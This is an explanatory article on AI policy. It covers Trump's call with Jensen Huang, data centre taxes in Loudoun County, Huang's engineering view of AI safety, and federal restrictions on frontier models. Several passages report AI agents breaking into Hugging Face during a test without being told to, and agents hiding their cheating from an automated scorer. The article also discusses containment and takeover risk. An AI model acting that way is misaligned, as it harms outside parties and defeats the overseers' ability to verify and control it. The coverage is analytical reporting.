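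### Loudoun County's numbers

Loudoun County, Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington, claims the highest concentration of data centres in the world and is the strongest example for Trump's claim. The table below uses City Journal's report of the county's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026. The *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a local group that wants the county to depend less on data centres, also puts data centres' share of local taxes at 45 per cent.

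The tax exemption was worth $1.94 billion to companies across Virginia in fiscal year 2025, the latest year with an official figure, according to the *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) from VEDP, the state's economic development agency. The table shows a third of that for Loudoun because the county has about 200 data centres, out of more than 600 in the state according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*.

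| Loudoun County | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from data centres | about $1.3 billion | $417 million on buildings, $879 million on equipment |
| Taxes per resident | about $2,950 | 440,000 residents |
| Permanent jobs | about 10,000 | 200 sites with about 50 employees each |
| Taxes per permanent job | about $130,000 | the figures above |
| State sales tax given up | about $650 million | a third of $1.94 billion |

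The figures for jobs and the exemption are rough. The estimate of 50 employees is an average for completed sites, and Loudoun's may employ more or fewer people. Companies in Loudoun may also buy more or less than a third of Virginia's exempt equipment.

Even so, data centres matter to Loudoun much more as taxpayers than as employers. The county estimates that it spends about 4 cents on services for every dollar it collects from them, compared with 25 cents for typical commercial property. According to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), the county has used the money for schools and roads and has cut property taxes by about 30 per cent over a decade. But Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper, reports that the average homeowner's tax bill will still rise by about $141 because homes have gone up in value.

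### What the state gives up

Loudoun collects the property tax, but all of Virginia pays for the exemption. It costs $1.94 billion, or roughly $220 for each of about 8.8 million Virginians. Loudoun's residents bear less than $100 million of that, while their county collects $1.3 billion. Counties with no data centres share the cost but get none of this property tax. The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group, also argues that local revenue does not replace what the state forgoes.

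Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that each dollar the state gave up through its data centre tax exemption generated about 48 cents in additional state revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If that ratio still held in fiscal year 2025, the exemption cost the state about $1 billion net that year.

Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), gives a much more favourable figure of $5.3 billion in other state and local revenue from the industry over two years, when the exemption was worth about $3.2 billion. But this total includes local taxes, most of which stay in a few counties, and taxes from data centres that companies might have built in Virginia anyway. The auditors' ratio is better evidence about the state's treasury, though DLA Piper's total better shows how much money the industry brings to all of Virginia's governments.

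Opponents go further and say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in, as Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*. These figures make that doubtful. Loudoun's $1.3 billion and the $294 million that neighbouring Prince William County collected for 2024 total about $1.6 billion, before counting the rest of the state. However, the exemption grew by half between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and if it has kept growing at that rate, the opponents may be right by now.

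Virginia's Senate tried to end the exemption this year, but lawmakers kept it and instead taxed data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour they use. Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reports that the tax could raise up to $600 million a year, part of it for places such as Arlington and Alexandria that bear the costs of regional growth. The maximum would recover more than half of the estimated $1 billion loss. By 15 December, a panel of lawmakers is due to recommend further ways to raise revenue from the industry, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*.

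Trump told Huang that data centres make people and states wealthy. In Virginia, the clearest beneficiary has been a county, while the state has given up about a billion dollars a year to attract the industry.

### Why Loudoun may not be typical

Loudoun had a long head start. America Online moved its headquarters there in 1996, around the same time as an exchange point that carried much of the early internet's traffic. When the early internet companies collapsed, they left behind large amounts of unused fibre-optic cable. Northern Virginia now has more than twice the data-centre capacity of Beijing, its closest competitor, and companies want to be near the servers already there. Loudoun was also prosperous to begin with, and by one measure it is the richest county in America.

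A county that approves its first data centre today has none of this. Prince William is next door to Loudoun and shares many of its advantages, but Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) gives total data-centre taxes of $293.7 million. That is roughly $600 for each of its half a million or so residents, a fifth of Loudoun's figure for two and a half years later. Prince William's data-centre revenue had grown by 77 per cent in a year, so it may partly catch up.

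### The comparison with oil

When Trump called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", he may have meant that the economy will depend on it as it has depended on oil. That forecast could well come true, but the comparison is much weaker as a promise to the places that host data centres.

Norway grew rich from oil because the state owned it and took most of the profit. City Journal compares Loudoun's data centres to a Norwegian oil field, since the county can save some of the income. But Loudoun owns neither the buildings nor the chips. It taxes the equipment at $4.15 a year per $100 of assessed value. The profits go to the companies that run the data centres and to suppliers such as Nvidia, whose shareholders may live anywhere. Local landowners have done better. One businessman sold 97 acres for $615 million, more than ten times what the land had sold for four years earlier.

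Alaska can also charge oil companies a lot because they can't move its oil to another state. A technology company can put a data centre in any state with enough power, so states compete by offering tax breaks. Virginia created its exemption after losing a project to North Carolina.

An oil field may produce for decades, but chips start losing value as soon as a company installs them. Marketplace reports that data centres yield less tax as they age, so Loudoun has had to keep approving new ones to maintain its revenue. City Journal, by contrast, reports that revenue from existing sites keeps rising as their owners install more expensive chips. Whether revenue from an existing site rises or falls depends on whether its owner keeps buying new chips.

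About two-thirds of Loudoun's data-centre revenue comes from equipment. If companies stopped upgrading and that equipment lost a fifth of its assessed value in a year (an illustrative rate), the county would lose about $176 million, or 6 per cent of all its tax revenue. Loudoun has set up a stabilisation fund to cushion shortfalls and pays for most of it with data-centre taxes.

### Who has refused permits

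Trump criticised states for refusing permits, but most of the refusals had come from cities and counties. New York was the first state to impose a pause. On 14 July 2026 its governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York. In early September Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named the states where a statewide pause might come next.

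The call did not slow local restrictions on data centres. In the same week, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban and eight more places approved new moratoriums, according to Urbano (2026) in the trade newsletter *Data Centers*. Eight days after the call, Prince William County's board voted unanimously to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

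Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that by 4 November voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres during the year, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. Places that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centres than average, but Kiplinger cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area. After the election, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

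Loudoun's support for data centres had been wavering. On 1 September its supervisors delayed a vote on a proposal to stop 23 projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). In October Amazon dropped its plans for a former university campus in the county after residents and officials fought them (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

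On 17 November, Loudoun County's supervisors voted to pause data centre applications. The pause lasts 10 months according to *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026), but 12 months according to *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026), which adds that it also covers electrical substations. A retired teacher in the county had told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the data centres, but replacing all the revenue they bring in would cost a household of three almost $9,000 a year. The pause applies to new projects, so Loudoun can still tax the 200 data centres it already has.

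## Huang's view of safety and Nvidia's stake in it

Chips are the most expensive equipment in an AI data centre, and Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else, so Huang had a strong financial reason to agree with Trump that America should keep building. The two men disagreed more about whether AI is dangerous than their phone call suggested.

### What Huang said off the phone

Trump thought people who warned about AI were taking part in a hoax or conspiracy. Huang told the same audience that Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had shown "great courage" in raising his concerns. Scribner reports that Huang rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but also advised any company that felt "out of control" to pause or slow its work. The Straits Times reports that Huang thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

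Huang was treating the fear as a false alarm raised by sincere people. He had earlier questioned the motives of AI companies, though not those of employees like Coxon. In July he told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, and that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) adds that he suspected some companies of wanting regulations "to their advantage". A few days before the call, he asked a Goldman Sachs conference who wouldn't want their market to be "hysterical about their product".

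At Dreamforce, the day after the call, Huang sounded much closer to Trump. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said. Stanciuc also quotes him telling the industry to "run as fast as you can". Three months earlier, he had argued that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). The two statements are compatible if he thinks existing rules already supply what AI needs, but more likely Amodei's essay made him warier of regulation.

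On 18 September he went further. He wanted the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), and in the same interview he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees a hardening here. To call a prediction "not grounded in science" is to criticise the evidence for it, while "zero" is a prediction of its own. (The headline has the wrong month, as only four days separated the two remarks.)

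If the evidence is too thin to support an estimate of 10 per cent, it is also too thin to support zero. Huang limited his claim to 2030, and many people who worry about AI would give a very low figure for the end of the world by then. But that is no reason to dismiss a danger that may come later.

Dina also thinks going as fast as possible is the opposite of pacing. Huang can reasonably reply that he meant both, because a company can go as fast as possible while it has control and slow down if it starts to lose it. His advice then depends on whether a company can tell that it is losing control.

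### Safety as engineering

Huang explained his reasoning most fully to Ezra Klein of The New York Times, in a podcast published on 23 September. He sees an AI system as a product, and making it safe as part of making it work. A company can test the product before anyone uses it and hold it back if it has doubts. If it releases something dangerous anyway, it will face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges, and its customers can go elsewhere. Huang therefore thinks companies already have the power and the incentive to be careful, and need neither new laws nor an agreement with their rivals to slow down.

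He applied this to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which he saw two engineering problems, according to Dina (2026) in *'Don't ship the product'*. One was containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant making clear to an agent what it must not do while pursuing its goal.

Few safety researchers would object to calling these engineering problems. OpenAI's response in August consisted largely of better monitoring, alignment and security. But engineering problems vary widely in how hard they are and how long they take to solve, and commercial fusion power remains unsolved after some seventy years of work.

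Huang's experience is with chips, where testing works very well. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design. Chip designers have a strong incentive to check their work because nobody can rewire a chip after it is made. In 1994 Intel had to offer replacements for Pentium processors that made rare division errors, at a cost of $475 million.

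Engineers could prove that the Pentium was faulty because everyone agrees on the right answer to a division. Testers can't check an AI agent the same way because nobody has a complete list of the things it must not do. An agent may also try to pass by deception, which makes verification much harder. OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their cheating from the automated scorer, whereas the Pentium made the same errors whether or not anyone was checking.

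### What Huang's own numbers imply

Huang told Klein that most AI companies today put 80 per cent of their effort into capability, the opposite of Nvidia. He expects that balance to reverse and thinks the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

He did not say how this would affect the pace of AI, but a rough calculation is possible if effort means compute. Suppose a company now uses 100 units of compute, 80 to make its models more capable and 20 to evaluate them.

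| | Capability | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The balance flips, with the same total | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| The balance flips and evaluation grows tenfold | 50 | 200 | 250 |

If total compute stays the same, compute for capability falls by three-quarters. Even if compute for evaluation grows tenfold, compute for capability falls from 80 units to 50. Capabilities would then probably grow more slowly, unless researchers found more efficient methods. Huang opposes a general slowdown, but the change he predicts in how companies work could easily produce one.

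In the last row, the company also needs two and a half times as much compute, which Nvidia would want to supply. A slowdown that moved work from capability to safety might therefore cost Nvidia nothing, but one in which companies bought less compute would hurt it.

The table is also relevant to the "false choice" between speed and safety. The choice is false if a company can always buy more chips, because it can then do more safety work without doing less of anything else. But chips, power or skilled people are usually scarce, so the company has to choose. Huang accepted this when he told companies that feel out of control to pause.

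### Whether anyone is forcing the labs

Klein asked Huang about an open letter describing the intense competitive pressure on each AI company not to slow down alone. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed it by then. Huang rejected the premise, saying "These are companies with agency," according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). He said he couldn't accept that the American public was pushing them to launch untested products.

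The letter, however, was about competitors rather than the public. Huang is right that a company under pressure from rivals can still choose to be careful, as OpenAI's pause in August showed. But that pressure makes the choice harder, and a rule that applied to everyone would reduce the pressure.

He also told Klein that it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules to slow down. He has a point about product liability, since a company that wants to be careful should not need protection from the people it harms. "We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," Huang said, but antitrust law may penalise companies for slowing down together. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

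Huang disagreed with Amodei less than this suggests, because he supported third-party safety auditors, as the employees did in their letter. Auditors would help with the weakest part of his advice, that a company should act when it feels out of control. For most of July, OpenAI did not know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, so it did not feel out of control.

### Harm to outsiders

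A company suffers in the market when its customers are harmed or fear they will be. Intel's customers had bought the faulty chips, so they complained and Intel paid. Hugging Face was not the customer for the models OpenAI was testing, and someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters lost nothing when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such users may leave in disgust, but they have little selfish reason to. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) links incidents of this kind to agents from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

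Lawsuits can do better here, because someone with no ties to the company can sue. But the victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders. The victim would also have to win. The main American law against hacking covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this one. A negligence claim would be more promising, though courts have little experience judging how carefully a company should contain a swarm of agents.

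TechSpot reports that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face. If so, it owns the victim of the incident Huang was discussing and has a direct interest in better containment. Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI, and suppliers are often reluctant to sue large customers.

The history of cars suggests that lawsuits are useful but insufficient. Huang told Boak that society would adapt to AI as it had to cars, by building sidewalks and crosswalks and stopping children from playing in the street. Governments did much of that work, and they also set speed limits and licensed drivers. In 1916 a New York court held Buick liable for a wheel that collapsed, and other courts followed. Americans had therefore been able to sue careless carmakers for decades when Congress decided in 1966 that cars needed federal safety standards. Huang's comparison supports his view in June, when he wanted some regulation, better than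 his view at Dreamforce.

### Models that nobody ships

Huang told Klein, "Don't ship the product." That rule is enough for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it would not have stopped the July attack, which happened during a test. A company can follow the rule and still use its most capable model every day to write code and design the next one.

Huang recognised this, so he also talked about containment. He proposed a much stronger measure than Amodei had asked for, telling Klein that if the labs said there was no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great.

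But no lab is likely to say that. After the July attack, OpenAI said it would isolate its tests better, and it probably can. The difficult case is a company that believes it can contain its models but cannot prove it. Anthropic was close to this position in the summer, judging by METR's review of its risk report. Huang's rule is clear for labs that have solved containment or given up on it, but it gives little guidance to those in between, where the leading companies are.

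It is also unclear who "we" refers to. A chief executive can stop a company's own experiments, but only a government could shut down a lab that wanted to continue, and it would need legal authority. No federal law required OpenAI to show that its models were safely contained before it tested them. Giving the government the power to close a lab before an accident may require one of the new laws that Huang opposes.

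By October Huang sounded more confident. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*, Nolan (2026) reports that he called the technology "completely in our control", believed AI agents could be contained, and thought society should not tolerate cyber incidents. "No incidents" is a stricter standard than most regulators set, and after July it was clear that the industry had not met it. Huang also said that "doomers" should stop working on AI. If they did, the companies would lose many of the people most likely to look for failures in containment.

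Huang was touring Europe at the time to promote open models. The decision to release a model matters even more when it is open, because nobody can take it back afterward.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability makes a company careful only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and one of its experiments has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removes the danger would therefore be worth the money to society but not to the owners.

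The gap widens as the possible damage grows. In the extreme case of an AI takeover, there may be no court left to hear the lawsuit, so liability would add almost nothing to the reasons a company's managers already have to avoid an outcome that would harm them too.

Huang's comments to Klein show that he partly recognises the limits of liability. He called the potential liability "incredible", but when he imagined experiments that nobody could contain, he talked about closing labs rather than compensating victims. Similarly, operators of American nuclear reactors must carry insurance, but they also need a licence before they start, because a lawsuit after a meltdown would come too late to prevent the harm.

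He doesn't think such harm is realistic. He told Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of societal destruction was "irresponsible", and cited Hinton's mistaken past advice to stop training radiologists. That mistake is a fair reason to trust Hinton's forecasts less, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. On the numbers above, the company's incentives would be five times too weak even if the chance were 1 per cent.

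His argument works best for ordinary products. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue, other customers hear about it, and the company can afford to pay. The critics he was answering were worried about incidents where at least one of these things would not be true.

### What Nvidia could lose

Nvidia depends on AI data centres for most of its revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, about a year before the summit, data centres brought in $51.2 billion of its $57.0 billion revenue, or 90 per cent, according to its accounts. Four direct customers accounted for 61 per cent of revenue. Some of them build servers for other companies, so the figure doesn't show exactly whose spending Nvidia relies on. The largest accounted for 22 per cent, and if it had halved its orders, Nvidia's revenue would have fallen by more than $6 billion that quarter.

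Nvidia's interest differs from Anthropic's. A limit on the whole industry might suit a company near the front, as Burry argued, but a supplier gains nothing from preserving its customers' current ranking. At a December 2025 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Huang described Nvidia as a platform that works with every AI company (transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*). He therefore has little reason to worry about which lab wins, as long as they all keep buying from Nvidia.

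Huang told Klein that alarmism was damaging the industry, including local support for data centres. That would hurt Nvidia even if no company slowed its training. Nvidia's stake doesn't make his engineering argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his confidence against evidence from people outside the chip business.

Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on 14 September as investors judged the danger to the company. Boak put its value at roughly $5 trillion in June. At that value, the fall would amount to about $170 billion, though the exact loss depends on the share price that day.

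The call probably caused little of that fall, which Bloomberg attributed to the weekend's talk of slowing AI. The earliest clip that Scribner links to was posted on X at about 2.56 p.m. New York time, based on the time encoded in the post's ID number. The stock market had been open for almost five and a half hours by then and closed at 4 p.m.

The call therefore came before trading ended. Trump's promise not to stop the industry might have reassured some investors in the last hour, but a closing price cannot show that, and the shares still ended the day well down. Trump may also have had the slump in mind when he called. In November, when an interviewer asked whether a fall in technology shares had affected his thinking about Huang, he answered, "Probably so." There is no comparable statement about September.

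### Dinner, late calls and a ballroom

The friendship began in 2025, when Huang was in Florida to receive an award and Trump invited him to dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Huang went with his wife, Lori. He told Boak that Trump was charismatic and asked a lot of questions, and that since then the president had talked to him only about jobs, industry, national security and "winning". Trump would call him in the middle of the night about these topics. In 2026 Trump had Air Force One pick Huang up in Alaska on the way to a state visit to China.

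Huang has publicly returned Trump's favours. Semafor's *Nvidia CEO 'proud and delighted' to support Trump ballroom* (2025) reports that Nvidia helped pay for the president's new ballroom and that Huang's relationship with Trump had helped the company win valuable policy decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that Huang had time for a "$1 million-a-head dinner" but not to testify before a Senate committee.

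Huang told Boak that Americans should want any president to succeed, whatever their politics. He may be sincere, but a sensible executive would also say this when the government decides where he may sell his products. The September phone call was public and Trump has great power over Nvidia, so there is reason to give more weight to what Huang said after hanging up.

### Selling chips to China

Export controls were the policy that mattered most to Nvidia. Huang argued against tight controls at CSIS on 3 December 2025. He said America had "conceded" the world's second-largest technology market and the ban had not held China back. Chinese chipmaking, he said, was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent. He expected China to build its own complete set of AI technology and then export it.

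Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits. The timing suggests a connection, but Huang had been lobbying for months and Trump also liked the revenue.

Huang's growth figures, with Chinese output doubling every year and everyone else's growing by a quarter, imply that China will catch up quickly. But the analysis that Anthropic cites forecast that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia in computing capacity. Both could be right, because "chipmaking" includes many simple chips that are useless for training AI.

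ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* goes through the layers of the AI industry, from energy to applications, and concludes that only Nvidia and its competitor AMD gain commercially from exporting AI chips to China. Huang would answer that America gains too if Chinese developers keep building on American technology. This argument is reasonable when applied to market share but much weaker when applied to frontier AI, where compute is America's largest advantage.

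This makes the two men's agreement about China rather odd. Trump suggested that people who wanted to slow AI down were helping China, and Huang promised not to let that happen. Yet Huang wanted to sell China more chips, which are what its AI companies lack most, and Trump had already let him sell some. The two men may mean different things by winning. Huang told CSIS that whoever applies a technology "first and most" wins the industrial revolution. A country can do that without having the best model.

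### The resignation and the return

In November 2026 Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. NPR covered the decision in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026).

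In a CNBC interview reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump said he had been in touch with Nvidia's board "directly and indirectly" and felt strongly that Huang should return. He said the board asked for an assurance about national security, and the government gave one. "We have to protect our geniuses," he said. He also said he had discussed Huang at length with President Xi, who called Huang brilliant.

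The interviewer asked about a report that the person had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer. "Well, who isn't in contact?" Trump replied, adding that China probably speaks to everybody. In September he had suggested, without evidence, that China might be among those who wanted to hold American AI back. In November he was asked about a specific report on someone close to his friend, and he shrugged it off. He may have been right to do so if his investigators had found nothing, but he applied very different standards in the two cases.

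These events happened two months after the phone call, so they cannot explain why Huang was polite on it. But they affect how much weight to give his later comments on AI policy, because Huang now owes his job partly to the president, at least by the president's account.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

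The smuggling is awkward for his view that the government only needs to apply the laws it has. Export controls are existing law, and people broke them even though Nvidia has strong reason to know where its most valuable products go. Huang was slow to believe it was happening. Lawmakers signalled that they would continue their investigation.

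## How the call compares with what the US government did

Trump told Huang that the fear of an AI takeover was a hoax, but this didn't change any rules. Federal agencies act on statutes, regulations and signed orders, and a remark on a phone call is none of these. An executive order Trump had signed in June, under which the government can examine the most capable AI models before release, was still in force after the call.

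That summer, the Trump administration had held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models. Those actions are better evidence of its policy than the president's remarks, although officials and companies do listen to such remarks for hints about what he will do next.

### The order of 2 June

The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had postponed a White House ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

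Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published on the White House's website, officials design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

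PBS News describes this as vetting for up to a month before public release, but the 30 days in the order come before release to the partners. If only the partners then have the model for a few weeks, the public waits longer than a month.

Companies can decline all of this. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statutory power or a new law. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as a sign that the administration had "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers chose not to take part.

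### Two releases held back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using it. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if they are in the United States. A company whose customers sign up online can't easily tell which of them are foreigners, which probably explains why Americans lost access too. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

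This raised the question of whether the government had singled out Anthropic (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). There was reason to suspect it had, because the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and wanted to label it a "supply chain risk".

But on 26 June OpenAI said it would at first show its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news", as OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. The feud with Anthropic is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

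| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on access to top models | Binds agencies, but companies may decline |
| 12 June | Commerce applies export controls to two Anthropic models | Binds Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None, but OpenAI complies |
| Early August | The White House finishes its voluntary testing framework | Voluntary, with a secret text |
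| 14 September | Trump posts about AI and phones Huang | None |

### Why critics call this licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the government's new powers over AI models a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that they work like a licensing system although no law created one. In a licensing system, a company must meet a standard and get an official's permission before it sells something, and it faces a penalty if it sells without permission.

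The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by the progressive think tank's head of technology policy, argues that the administration now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it to the public. No single step amounts to licensing, it argues, but together they do. In this account, the treatment of Anthropic serves as the penalty, because it shows every other developer what can happen to a model the government dislikes.

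Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme in which they chose which organisations got early access to models with strong hacking skills. By mid-July the administration was making that choice, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

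That denial is technically correct. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any licensing law, because none existed. But the company had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, and few companies would then treat a request as optional. One order and one request are little evidence of a "system", but they affected two of the leading developers within two weeks.

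The criticism came from the right as well as the left. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also said that an involuntary approval regime lay behind the voluntary programme. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model had been released. An ordinary licensing system has published rules, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so it objected to how the government did it.

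Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the disorder partly on officials' attitude to the risks. "Because there has been some dismissiveness of the risks, there's been no preparatory work," he told Politico, according to PYMNTS. Khan worked for Trump's opponents, but the dates support him. The June order gave officials until 1 August to design their test for hacking ability, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic seven weeks before that deadline.

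Conner also worries about favouritism. He suggests that under secret rules, a president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out under a secret system. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and court review.

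### Misuse and takeover

Pulling a model from the market as too dangerous in June and calling the danger of AI a hoax in September are not necessarily inconsistent, because someone can fear what people will do with a model without fearing what the model will do by itself. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a bank, that is misuse. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and an AI takeover would be a far more extreme case of the same kind.

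The June order is mainly about misuse. The Congressional Research Service says it focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and continues a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks and other outside threats. The ban on foreigners also fits a concern about misuse, because it limits who can give the model instructions. It would not make a model that escaped human control any less dangerous.

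Trump could therefore restrict Fable and dismiss the fear of a takeover without contradicting himself.

However, the two fears are harder to separate in practice. A model that can break into a company for a criminal can also do it for its own purposes if it is misaligned. The botnet that Amodei fears would rely on the same hacking skills that the NSA is supposed to measure. Testing for those skills therefore measures part of what would make a takeover possible, however the president describes it.

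The order also does little about accidents inside the companies. Its 30-day period comes just before a release, but the July attack happened during a test, so the government could have followed the order perfectly and still learned nothing about those agents in time.

A memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June comes closer to the takeover question. According to the Congressional Research Service, it says AI systems for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Generals want controllable weapons for many ordinary reasons, so this does not show that Trump fears a takeover. But the memorandum treats control as something a developer has to build in and might fail to achieve, and Amodei's argument starts from the same premise.

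Trump's promise that progress "will not be stopped" is harder to reconcile with what his administration did that summer. It had kept two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days and delayed the broad launch of an OpenAI model by at least 12 days. Those delays did not slow training, which was what Amodei wanted to slow. But the federal government had already imposed a slowdown in one common sense of the word, by delaying the release of finished models.

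### The "sick conspiracy" post

Trump used this phrase on Truth Social on Monday 14 September 2026, before he phoned Huang, in response to the weekend's calls for a slowdown. Jackson and Rozen (2026) had reported it for Reuters by 10.06 a.m. Eastern time, just after 7 a.m. in Los Angeles, in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*.

He wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He then said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. The accusation therefore covered opponents of data centres as well as people worried about safety. He did not name the conspirators.

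In the same series of posts, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and gave Amodei as his example. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) connects that claim with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk and the temporary ban in June.

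Trump was arguing that the government already had enough control over AI, not that AI needed none. He is right that it has some, as Anthropic's case shows. But export controls restrict who may use a technology, and they are poorly suited to making a company test its models or contain its agents. The criminal laws that prosecutors are to prioritise under the June order are aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes, not at accidents like the July attack.

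If the guardrail is one person, it also lasts only while that person is in office and paying attention. Someone who trusts Trump completely could still want a written rule for the next president.

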